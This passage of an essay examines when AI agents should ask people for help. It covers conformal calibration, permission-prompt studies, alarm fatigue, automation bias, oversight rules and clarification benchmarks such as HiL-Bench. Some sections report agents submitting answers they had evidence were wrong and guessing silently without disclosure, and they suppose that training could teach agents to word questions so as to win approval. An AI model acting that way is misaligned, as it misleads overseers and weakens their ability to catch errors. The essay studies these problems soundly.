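A guarantee of 85% allows 15 failures in 100 tasks, no matter how serious they are. Putting a donut in the wrong place counts the same as putting a metal bowl in the microwave. Unlike the cost rule, KnowNo uses the same cut-off for every task in a calibration set, however high the stakes. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* similarly criticizes the wider field for giving priority to including the correct answer over keeping losses low.

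KnowNo also counts safe and unsafe failures together, so a designer who knows only the success rate can't tell how many were of each kind. If the robot offers several wrong options, the person can stop it before it acts, but if only one option passes the cut-off and it is wrong, the robot carries it out.

The designer could calibrate dangerous tasks separately and give them a smaller error allowance, but an allowance of *ε* requires at least 1/*ε* − 1 examples, which is 19 for an allowance of 5%, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. With fewer, the cut-off would lie beyond the largest score, and the robot would have to keep every option and always ask. To promise that fewer than one pour in 1,000 goes wrong, the laboratory would need about a thousand labeled examples of similar pours, including bottles the robot had misread.

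## Does asking keep people in control?

A robot that asks about everything can meet almost any success target if people answer correctly, but its success rate does not measure whether people control what it does. To control it, people must learn about a doubtful decision while they can still change it, and they need enough time and information to judge it. Asking gives them a chance to decide, but it does not guarantee that they have enough time or information.

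### What does a silent guess take away?

Suppose the software agent suspects that the database ignored its country filter, but it reports 4,812 German cancellations without mentioning its doubt. The manager has no reason to object, and if the number later causes trouble, nobody can tell from the logs whether the agent missed the problem or noticed it and guessed.

When agents don't report their doubts, the engineers who run the database also miss a warning that it is faulty, and this matters more as the number of agents grows. Suppose 100 agents each run into the ignored filter once a week and work out the right count 90% of the time. If they all stay silent, ten managers a week get a wrong number, and each may think it is an isolated mistake. If every agent records its doubt, the engineers get 100 reports a week about the same filter. Most of those reports come from agents that got the count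 right, so their managers had nothing to complain about.

### What can disclosure restore?

Disclosed resolution gives people much of this back without making the agent wait. It works best when someone can reverse the action or when its effects start later. For example, an agent that is unsure about a refund could schedule it for 5 p.m. and tell the manager why it has doubts. If the manager doesn't read the message before 5 p.m., the refund goes out just as it would have after a silent guess, although an investigator will find a record of the agent's doubts.

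For the German cancellations, a useful record would contain:

- the exact query and the raw result
- the two readings that fit the result
- the reading the agent chose, and why
- any checks it ran and what they showed
- what it did on the strength of the result, and how to undo it

The harness should write as much of the record as it can, because models rarely gave a warning unprompted in the tests by Yang and colleagues. Ordinary code can save the query, the result and the outcome of each check every time. Only the model can give a reason for its choice, and that reason may not be what drove the choice. If neither the model nor a check detects the ambiguity, the record will contain the raw result but no sign of a problem.

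Caveats also take up attention. If agents raise false alarms as often as those in Kraishan's study did, a manager who reads 20 sound reports a day will find unnecessary caveats in about five of them and may start skipping all caveats. One option is to show the manager only the doubts that could change a decision and send the rest to a log, where a program counts them by source. People can then notice a sudden increase without reading the individual entries. If agents normally doubt 1% of a tool's results and the share jumps to 20% one morning, someone should inspect the tool.

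### How often does a coding agent stop to ask?

The best field data on agents' questions comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which examined about 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupted it more often as tasks got more complex, but its requests for clarification rose faster and outnumbered the interruptions.

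The table gives the five most common reasons Claude Code stopped. The last column sorts them by what the agent needed.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops | What it needed from the user |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | A preference |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | An observation |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The user's intention |
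| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | Access |
| To get approval before an action | 11% | Permission |

Only the stops to ask for diagnostic information are clearly about the state of the world, and even those may have happened because the agent couldn't run a test itself, rather than because an observation was ambiguous. Most of the other stops are about what the user wants or allows.

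The users' reasons for interrupting suggest that Claude Code also failed to ask when it should have. The most common reason, at 32%, was to provide missing technical context or corrections. Some of those users presumably knew something that Claude Code needed but had not asked for.

Users gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience, but they also interrupted it more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving its actions in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. People with about ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and experienced users interrupted around 9%, where a turn is the stretch from when the agent starts working to when it stops. Anthropic interprets both trends as people moving from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong.

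That interpretation is plausible, but the numbers don't prove it. An agent that doesn't stop for approval can do more in one turn, which gives the user more to interrupt. The interruption rate per turn could then rise even if people were watching less closely. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users let more than 90% of steps pass without intervening.

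Anthropic states several limits of its study. Claude Code may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and product features such as Plan Mode, in which it proposes a plan before acting, may affect how often it asks. Claude sorted the stops into categories, and privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data. The sessions come from one company's product and mostly involve software, which people can test before they release it. The agent consults people more on hard tasks, but the study doesn't measure whether their answers improved the work, so it doesn't show that people control the outcome.

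A second part of the study covered 998,481 individual actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. If a system can identify those actions reliably, it could pause for a person before each one without interrupting people often.

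### Do people read what they approve?

Unlike a clarification request, a permission prompt comes from the harness, which shows it whenever the agent attempts a certain kind of action, such as running a command, whether or not anything is in doubt. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. That figure alone doesn't show that users are careless, because most of the commands are probably safe.

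A controlled experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it.

Approval at that level of care provides almost no protection. Suppose one command in 100 is dangerous, and a user approves every safe command and 86.4% of the dangerous ones. An approved command then has a 0.87% chance of being dangerous, compared with 1% before review.

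The testers also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like fatigue or habit, though testers who reached 50 prompts may also have worked at a different speed from the others.

Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which a separate automated check, called a classifier, reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89.0%. It blocked 800 that testers approved, while testers caught six that it let through. Adding the human check to auto mode would have raised the total blocked to 943, or only 89.6%.

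This result warrants caution because Anthropic published it to support making auto mode the default, and the testers had no code of their own to lose. The post also gives no figure for how many safe commands auto mode blocked in the experiment, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

Data from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. A model classified 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval as containing a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the sessions in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences between the users or their tasks could explain some of the gap.

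People seem to look more closely at some decisions than others. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. This gap doesn't measure attention directly, because a plan gives users more to disagree with, and they may reject it only because they prefer another approach. Still, it is a reason not to assume that people would answer a real clarification request with as little thought as they give a routine prompt.

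Hospitals have dealt with a similar problem for much longer. Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond less, or more slowly, to alarms after hearing many that don't matter. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded the alarms from 77 intensive care beds for 31 days. They counted 187 audible alarms per bed per day. They also checked 12,671 heart rhythm alarms by hand and found that 88.8% were false. Staff might stop responding when alarms are this frequent and so often false, but the study didn't measure whether they did.

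In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analyzed how 112 primary care clinicians responded to reminders from a computer system. With each additional reminder during a patient's visit, the clinicians became 30% less likely to accept one. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats. The researchers found no sign that new alerts became less effective over time, or that workload alone affected acceptance. If the same holds for agents, repeated and uninformative questions do more damage than a long working day. The study was observational, though, so sicker patients who triggered many reminders could account for part of the decline.

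### How a question steers its answer

The laboratory robot could ask the chemist, "The label reads 'water'. Is it OK to pour?" It could instead ask, "I can read only half of this label. It could be water or a solvent. Which is it?" The first question presents the robot's guess as a fact and makes "yes" the easy answer, so a chemist who trusts the robot may not look at the bottle.

Wording can change even what people report having seen. In *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction* (1974), Loftus and Palmer showed students a film of a car accident. They asked some students how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other, and asked others the same question with "smashed into" instead of "hit". A week later, they asked both groups whether they had seen broken glass. The film showed none, but 16 of the 50 students who had heard "smashed into" said yes, compared with seven of the 50 who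 had heard "hit".

Showing the raw evidence helps, but a suggested answer beside it can still mislead. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested for this bias by having 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers made some of the suggestions wrong on purpose.

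| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists could see the images throughout. The gap includes both the benefit of a right suggestion and the harm of a wrong one, so it is larger than the harm alone. But the most experienced group still gave the right rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. If an agent asks a person to confirm its best guess, the person may approve a mistake.

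A better question therefore includes the observation, the interpretations that fit it, and any evidence against the one the agent favors. The agent can withhold its own guess until the person has answered. It should also accept "I can't tell", since a person shown a poor image may otherwise guess. The person's answer can still be wrong, as the Waymo worker's reply about the school bus was.

Training could teach an agent to phrase questions in ways that get a "yes", even if nobody intended this. This could happen if developers reward the agent for finishing tasks and a "yes" lets it finish. Developers could test for it by having the agent ask about cases where the right answer is "no".

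### How many questions can two people answer?

Suppose 200 machines each ask one question an hour, and each question takes a person 30 seconds to answer. That comes to 100 minutes of work an hour. Two responders have 120 minutes between them, so the questions fill 83% of their time.

Questions don't arrive at even intervals, so some have to wait even though the responders seem to have time to spare. If questions arrive at random and answering times vary widely around 30 seconds, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 68 seconds before anyone starts on a question. A third responder would cut the average wait to about 7 seconds.

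Now suppose a storm or a software fault makes the machines ask four times as often. They send 800 questions an hour, and the two responders can answer 240. After an hour, 560 questions are waiting, and a new one will wait about two hours and 20 minutes. Even if the rate then returns to normal, the responders can answer only 40 more questions an hour than arrive, so the backlog takes 14 hours to clear. In practice it would shrink faster, because some machines would decide for themselves or give up. Waymo's cars ran into this kind of backlog during the San Francisco power failure.

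To keep up with 800 questions, an operator would need seven responders, who would be busy only 24% of the time on a normal day. Two responders could handle the same number if they spent 9 seconds on each question instead of 30, but they would probably make more mistakes. Those mistakes can make asking worse than not asking. In the earlier example of the half-hidden label, the average loss was 8 for asking the chemist and 10 for pouring. If hurrying raises the chemist's error rate from 5% to 8%, the average loss from asking becomes 3 + 8% × 100 = 11, and the robot would do better to pour.

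An operator can also combine questions. If 600 of the 800 questions have the same cause, one person could investigate it properly and send the answer to every machine. That saves hours of work but carries the same risk as Waymo's fleet-wide information about power failures.

### What do developers and the law require?

In their published rules, developers tell a model to consider how unclear the situation is and how much harm a mistake could do. They don't set a number of questions for it to ask.

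In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec (since updated), OpenAI tells its models to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". Its example is a model that is asked to "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files. The same passage covers a model that follows malicious instructions hidden in a website, where someone has deliberately made a tool result misleading.

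The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude also tells the model to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. On long tasks, where waiting for a person can waste a lot of time, Claude should look for ways to keep working, such as asking a question while it continues or making choices that are clear and reversible. The constitution says a pause is most likely to be worthwhile just before a potentially destructive action. It adds that Claude should preferably raise concerns before starting a task, because a half-finished job can do more harm than a finished one or none at all.

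In September 2026, Microsoft proposed stricter limits in a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026), which it released for public consultation. The draft is meant to guide model development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*) and covers only the models Microsoft builds itself (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*). It ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task, according to THE Journal (September 2026, "Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control"). Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

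OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules would probably have the robot pause before it pours when the label is half hidden. The rules help less with the count of 4,812, because the agent may not notice that anything is unclear.

The European Union's AI Act takes a different approach. Its Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and it addresses the people who oversee a system more than the system's own decisions about when to ask. Developers must design these systems so that overseers can:

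- understand what the system can and can't do, and detect anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state

The article doesn't require a person to approve each decision, with one main exception. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows some exemptions for police and border authorities. Two inattentive people could still miss most errors. If each caught 13.6% of errors, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, and they erred independently, together they would catch about 25%.

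The Act also requires high-risk systems to record events automatically (Article 12). This supports keeping a record of guesses that an agent would otherwise make silently, but a log of queries and results doesn't necessarily show that the system had a choice between two readings.

None of these duties applies yet. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists human oversight and record-keeping among the obligations that the European Commission proposed to delay. The original date for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, was August 2, 2026. The final amendments are now in force, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date as December 2, 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers. An agent that counts canceled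 contracts would normally fall outside both groups. The Act leaves most requirements for driverless cars to separate vehicle law.

### Do frequent questions preserve oversight or wear it out?

One argument for frequent questions is that agents judge their own work poorly. The models that Kaddour and colleagues tested could barely tell their good solutions from their bad ones, so an agent that chooses when to ask will often choose badly. A fixed rule, such as requiring approval before every payment, applies even when the agent hasn't noticed its mistake. People who answer regular questions may also stay more familiar with the work, which should help them when something goes wrong.

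Asking can fail to keep people in control because they stop paying attention, and some switch the questions off. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off. The checks were meant to put every action before a person, but these users let actions run without reviewing them first. Anthropic argues on similar grounds that regulators should not require approval of every action and should focus instead on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively. The company sells agents and benefits from lighter rules, but its experiment supports the claim that routine approval is a weak safeguard.

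Asking less often helps only if the agent picks the right actions to ask about. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions a day, of which five are dangerous. If it asks about all 100 and the person catches 5% of the dangerous ones, as the testers did late in a session, the person stops an average of 0.25 dangerous actions a day. Now suppose it asks about only 20, and the person catches 17% of the dangerous ones, as the testers did early on. If those 20 include four of the dangerous actions, the person stops 0.68 a day. If the agent picks the 20 at random, they include only one dangerous action on average, and the person stops 0.17 a day, which is worse than asking about everything. In this example, asking about 20 is better only if they include at least about 30% of the dangerous actions.

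Both approaches miss most of the danger in this example, so an operator would also want automated checks. The catch rates come from permission prompts, and people may catch much more when the agent asks a specific question and shows them the evidence. None of the studies above measured how well people keep paying attention when an agent asks only questions of that kind.

Some designers try to match the number of approvals to the situation. The University of Washington's *Designing AI agents that know when to step back* describes a prototype that adds explanations and approval steps when a task looks risky or the user seems unsure, then removes them. Early testers disagreed about the setting with the most interaction. One found it "too annoying because I had to approve everything", while others liked the guidance. Several didn't notice the adjustments until the designers pointed them out.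 The designers see this as a strength, but a person who doesn't notice that the approval steps are gone may believe they are still checking the agent's work when nobody is.

Operators can measure how attentive their staff are. Airports do this by inserting fake images of weapons into X-ray scans of bags and recording whether the screener spots them. A laboratory could do the same by sometimes having its robot ask about a deliberately mislabeled bottle. If the chemists catch nine of ten wrong labels when the robot asks five times a day, but only four of ten when it asks 50 times, the extra questions are probably making them less attentive. Ten tests are too few for a precise rate, so the laboratory would have to keep testing, and each test gives the chemists another question to answer.

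## How are agents that ask compared with agents that do not?

Researchers usually give an agent the same task under three conditions: it has all the information it needs, something important is missing and it has nobody to ask, or the same thing is missing but it can ask. Most of these tests use software tasks because a program can run and grade hundreds of them. The robot arm trials that compared looking with asking numbered only 36.

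### What the differences in score mean

*Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Martell and colleagues, 2026) used this design to test agents that build predictive models from tables of data. In one task, the agent predicts hourly bicycle rentals. The researchers renamed the rentals column "val_1", added a column called "val_2" that was an equally plausible target, and reworded the request so that it no longer showed which one to predict. When the agent was allowed to ask, it could put one question to a language model that knew the answer.

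Across 51 tasks of this kind, GPT-5.4 had an average score of 0.61 with full information, 0.32 with nobody to ask and 0.52 when it could ask, on a scale from 0 to 1. The differences can be read as follows:

- **0.61 − 0.32 = 0.29** is what the missing information was worth to the agent.
- **0.52 − 0.32 = 0.20** is what it recovered by asking, or about 69% of the loss.
- **0.61 − 0.52 = 0.09** is what it still lost, whether because it didn't ask, asked the wrong thing or failed to use the answer.

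These differences are meaningful only if the two versions of a task are identical except for the information the researchers removed. In *Ambig-SWE* (2025), an earlier test of code repair, the full version also included the developers' discussion of the problem, so part of the difference comes from those extra hints.

A good test also needs tasks that give the agent all the information it needs but still let it ask. Without them, an agent that asks every time can look as good as one that asks only when it has to.

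### HiL-Bench

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026), has 300 tasks, half of them code repairs and half database queries. Annotators put three to five gaps into each task, 1,131 in total. About 42% are missing details, such as how short a "quick pit stop" has to be. Another 36% are requests with several possible meanings, and 22% are contradictions, such as a question about northern California that names schools in the south.

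Many of the gaps become apparent only once the agent starts work. Claude Opus 4.6 found 63% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had to ask its questions without exploring.

A tool called `ask_human` stands in for a knowledgeable colleague. It uses a language model to compare each question with a list of the task's gaps. If the question is about one of them, the tool returns the exact answer. Otherwise, it returns "irrelevant question".

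In the table, a model passes a task if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Task and model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Gaps found | Questions that hit a gap | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database, GPT-5.3-Codex | 87% | 5% | 15% | 25% | 1.0 |
| Database, GPT-5.4-Pro | 86% | 17% | 23% | 38% | 1.7 |
| Database, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 34% | 60% | 47% | 6.6 |
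| Database, Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 38% | 62% | 62% | 4.5 |
| Code, GPT-5.3-Codex | 72% | 3% | 26% | 69% | 1.5 |
| Code, GPT-5.4-Pro | 64% | 2% | 31% | 61% | 1.8 |
| Code, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88% | 7% | 38% | 57% | 2.7 |
| Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 12% | 36% | 28% | 4.7 |

The models passed 64% to 91% of tasks with full information but only 2% to 38% when they had to judge when to ask. The GPT models asked few questions and missed most of the gaps. Claude sometimes recognized a problem and continued anyway. Elfeki and colleagues examined 20 database failures in which Claude had pursued the wrong goal or made something up, and in eight of them it submitted an answer despite having evidence that the answer was wrong.

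The drop in pass rates exaggerates how bad the models' judgment was, because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass and so can find most of the gaps but still fail most of the tasks. Suppose an agent finds each of four gaps 62% of the time, independently. It finds all four in 0.62⁴, or 15%, of attempts, and does so at least once in three attempts on 38% of tasks. Claude's pass rate on the database tasks is also 38%, but the exact match is partly luck, since the same calculation gives far too low a figure for the GPT models.

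### What does Ask-F1 reward?

The pass rate ignores how many questions an agent asks, so HiL-Bench also reports a score called Ask-F1. It combines precision, the share of questions that hit a gap, with recall, the share of gaps the agent asks about:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a task has five gaps and an agent settles four of them with 50 questions, its recall is 4/5, or 80%, but its precision is 4/50, or 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. If it had settled the same four gaps with five questions, its Ask-F1 would have been 80%.

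Ask-F1 keeps an agent from earning a high score by asking about everything, but the amount it penalizes extra questions is arbitrary. An agent that settles all five gaps with 50 questions scores 18% and can pass the task, while one that asks a single good question and guesses the rest scores 33% and will almost certainly fail. If mistakes would do serious harm, the agent with the lower score is the better choice. Ask-F1 also gives every gap the same weight, whether missing it would lead the agent to misformat a report or delete a customer's data.

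### How do newer models perform?

Models have improved a great deal since the paper appeared in April 2026. The leaderboard on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page showed these overall pass rates in early December:

| Model | Passed when it had to ask |
|---|---|
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 79.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 76.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 62.0% |
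| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.7% |

The paper's conclusion that no leading model recovered more than a fraction of its full-information performance is out of date. Muse Wonder must have recovered at least 80% of its full-information score, because that score is a pass rate and can't exceed 100%.

The leaderboard's scores are not directly comparable with the paper's. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.3% in the leaderboard table but 24% in older text on the same page, so Scale Labs may have changed the test or run it again. Two-thirds of the tasks are public, and developers may have trained newer models on them or on similar tasks.

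### Can training teach an agent when to ask?

Elfeki and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a smaller open-weight model, with rewards based on the two parts of Ask-F1. The model received 0.3 points for each question that identified a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end of the task, it also received a reward equal to the share of gaps it had found, up to 1 point.

These rewards imply a threshold for asking. If a task has four gaps, finding a new one earns 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 points. A question then raises the expected score if its chance of finding a new gap is above about 15%. A designer who valued people's time more could raise the penalty.

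After training on 120 tasks, the model found more gaps, asked fewer irrelevant questions and passed more of the 30 tasks held back for testing. Training on database tasks also improved results on code tasks, and training on code tasks improved results on database tasks. Elfeki and colleagues interpret this as a general ability to detect uncertainty that the agent can't resolve alone. But every task in the benchmark contains gaps, so the model could also have learned to expect them. Testing it on tasks without gaps would help to distinguish between these explanations.

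Earlier work also suggests that models can learn to ask. In *Can Code Language Models Learn Clarification-Seeking Behaviors?* (2025), training more than doubled the rate of good questions, to 51.9%, on programming problems that needed clarification. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* proposes rewarding questions for how much they reduce uncertainty about the user's goal, instead of for sounding fluent or polite.

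*Clarify or Answer* (Cao, Wen and Wang, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about pictures, such as whether a photograph was taken in the first or second half of the year. The answer can depend on where the photographer was. The paper also included examples that needed no clarification. After training, a Qwen model asked for clarification in 83% of the cases that needed it, up from 38%. About two-thirds of its requests were necessary both before and after training.

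On a separate set of pictures, the trained system answered 34.5% of questions correctly, compared with 20.5% for a version that always asked, even though asking carried no penalty. Asking needlessly can therefore lower accuracy as well as take up someone's time, perhaps because an unneeded answer distracts the model.

### Does telling an agent to be careful help?

Stoisser and colleagues tested two instructions. In the permissive one, they told the agent that it could ask one question. In the cautious one, they added that it should ask only if the request and data could not settle the matter, and that it would lose points for unnecessary questions.

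Besides the 51 tasks with two possible columns, the researchers used 61 tasks with no stated scoring rule, so an agent might not know, for example, whether to submit probabilities or yes-or-no answers. Each cell in the table gives how often the agent asked when information was missing, followed by how often it asked when none was missing.

| What was missing | Model | Permissive instruction | Cautious instruction |
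|---|---|---|---|
| Column to predict | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% / 100% | 67% / 2% |
| Column to predict | GPT-5.4 | 94% / 65% | 33% / 4% |
| Column to predict | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% / 51% | 94% / 0% |
| Scoring rule | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% / 100% | 5% / 5% |
| Scoring rule | GPT-5.4 | 100% / 87% | 0% / 0% |
| Scoring rule | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% / 33% | 70% / 0% |

For Claude and GPT, the cautious instruction mostly replaced over-asking with under-asking. But given the same instruction, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about nearly every unclear column and never asked unnecessarily. An instruction can evidently work well if the model can detect what is unclear.

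The missing scoring rule was harder to detect than the two unexplained columns. The columns are visible in the data, but a request without a scoring rule can look complete. When the agents had nobody to ask, they often mentioned the unclear column in their reasoning or code but almost never mentioned the missing rule.

The models also rarely disclosed their guesses. Gemini 3 Flash explicitly noted the unclear column in 64% of its runs, but in its final answers it never invited the user to correct its choice. The highest rate of such invitations for any model was 4%.

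Which instruction is better depends partly on how often information is missing. Suppose 10 of every 100 tasks have an unclear column. With the permissive instruction, GPT-5.4 would ask about 68 questions, nearly 60 of them unnecessary. With the cautious one, it would ask about seven questions, but it would ask nothing on roughly seven of the 10 unclear tasks. A test in which half the tasks are unclear doesn't show this difference in workload.

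### Why do some tests find a much smaller gap?

*Ask or Assume?* (2026) tested a multi-agent system that separates detecting missing information from writing code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system solved 69.4% of code repair tasks with missing details, compared with 61.2% for a single agent. The paper describes this as closing the gap to agents with complete instructions. The system asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones.

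Despite this result, the system might not do well on HiL-Bench. Even the single agent solved most of these tasks, whereas HiL-Bench excludes gaps that an agent could fill by guessing. The tasks also came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs that Elfeki and colleagues avoided because leading models had memorized many of them. A model that remembers a repair may not need the missing detail.

*CONTRA* (2026), a later paper, reports less favorable results for this method, which often missed necessary questions on another set of programming tasks. *CONTRA*'s own method searches widely for possible questions, then filters them. When limited to five questions, it had the best balance of precision and recall on all four models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5.

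The size of the gap also depends on how much information the researchers remove. *LHAW* removed one or two details from tasks that involve software tools. For Claude Opus 4.5, being able to ask raised the success rate by 13 points when one detail was missing and by 42 points when two were.

*LHAW* tests whether each missing detail matters by running agents without it. In 121 of its 285 tasks, every run fails, so the detail is critical. In 94, some runs succeed and the results vary, so the detail's effect is uncertain. In the other 70, every run succeeds in the same way, so the agent doesn't need to ask. The paper also measures how much success improves per question and concludes that GPT-5.2 asked too many questions and Gemini models asked too few.

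### Success rates can hide guesses

HiL-Bench and *LHAW* count a task as passed if one of three attempts succeeds, which rewards lucky guesses. An agent that picks at random between two readings on each attempt would be right at least once on 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% of tasks, but right all three times on only 12.5%. HiL-Bench limits this problem by making its gaps hard to guess, but few ambiguous observations outside a test are as hard to guess.

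In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) measured consistency by repeating tasks on a simulated desktop computer. An agent running on GPT-5 succeeded at least once in ten attempts on about 78% of tasks, but succeeded in all ten on only about 36%.

Clearer instructions made the agents more consistent. The share of tasks that GPT-5 completed three times out of three rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. It reached 63.2% when a simulated user explained what had gone wrong after a failed attempt and let the agent retry up to five times. When the agent learned only that it had failed, the share was 55.7%, so the explanation helped beyond the extra attempts. However, the simulated user knew the grading results, while a real manager who receives a wrong count may not know it is wrong.

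Measures of speed can mislead too. *ClarEval* reports the average turn at which an agent settles each missing detail, which was 1.5 for GPT-5-Coder and 2.4 for Qwen2.5-Coder. The average leaves out details that the agent never settles, so it is useful only alongside the share of details settled. An agent that settles one detail in its first turn and misses three others scores a perfect 1.0, while one that settles all four in successive turns scores 2.5.

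### How realistic are simulated people?

The simulated colleague in HiL-Bench replies at once, never gets tired and has the right answer for every gap. Its main flaw is that it sometimes rejects a valid question. Real people make mistakes, as the Waymo worker in Austin did. If a task needs four answers and each has a 5% chance of being wrong, all four are right only 81% of the time. Even an agent that asked all the right questions would then fail about a fifth of such tasks.

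Simulated users who chat more freely also differ from real ones. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, then compared them with 31 language models in the same role. On a 100-point scale of similarity to human users, groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best model scored 76.0.

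The models playing the users were more cooperative than people. They gave most of their information at the start, showed little real uncertainty, and tended to work around an agent's mistakes instead of objecting. Zhou and colleagues found that this made agents more successful with the models than with people. An agent may therefore need to ask a real customer more questions to get the same information.

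*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. Tests with simulated users understated agents' performance on hard tasks and overstated it on moderately hard ones. The simulated users were also poorer stand-ins for some groups of people, including speakers of Indian English.

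A variation of 9 points is slightly larger than the 8.2-point advantage reported in *Ask or Assume?*, although the tasks were different. Using the same simulated user for every agent reduces the problem when all the agents ask questions. It helps less when one agent never asks, because the simulated user's flaws then affect only the agents that do ask.

### What do the tests leave out?

How a benchmark selects its tasks can determine the result in advance. HiL-Bench accepted a task only if the reference models passed it at most 5% of the time without asking. This is a sensible way to study whether agents recognize that they need help, but it guarantees that an agent that never asks will do badly, so the results can't show how often asking is the better choice in ordinary work.

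HiL-Bench also leaves out gaps that an agent could fill by looking again at the files or database, so asking is always the right response. A fair test would include such gaps and treat asking about them as a mistake, or at least count it against the agent.

Few of these tests measure the burden of a question in units that an operator could use. Stoisser and colleagues did not count the wait for an answer toward the agent's time limit. *LHAW* lists interruption, delay and loss of trust as drawbacks of asking, but does not weigh them against the value of the answer, which it leaves to future work. The value-of-information experiments did assign a penalty to each question, but they used simulated answers.

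The tests also cover ambiguous instructions much more than ambiguous observations. Some of the gaps in HiL-Bench's tasks come from contradictory database descriptions, which are close to ambiguous observations. But the missing answer is still something a person knows or has decided, such as which of two rules takes priority.

No published study appears to compare agents that ask with agents that decide alone on ambiguous sensor data, using real people who can answer wrongly. The robot experiments by Zhang and colleagues came close, but the person who answered was always reliable. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* allowed for imperfect help but concentrated on when operators' help is useful, not on unclear sensor readings. Cao and colleagues used pictures and had GPT-4o invent plausible answers from the image. Some of those answers may have been wrong, but they are a poor substitute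 for a tired worker's mistakes, and the paper lists testing with people as an important next step.

### What would a fair comparison measure?

Both kinds of agent should face the same mixture of clear and ambiguous observations, with the same opportunities to look again. Researchers would need to record:

- **Silent error rate:** how often the agent makes a wrong guess without disclosing it
- **Harm-weighted loss:** the total cost of all errors, so that a fire counts for more than a spill
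- **Questions per task:** counted separately for clear and ambiguous observations
- **Waiting time:** the slowest answers as well as the average
- **Human error:** how often people answer wrongly when they see only what the agent can show them
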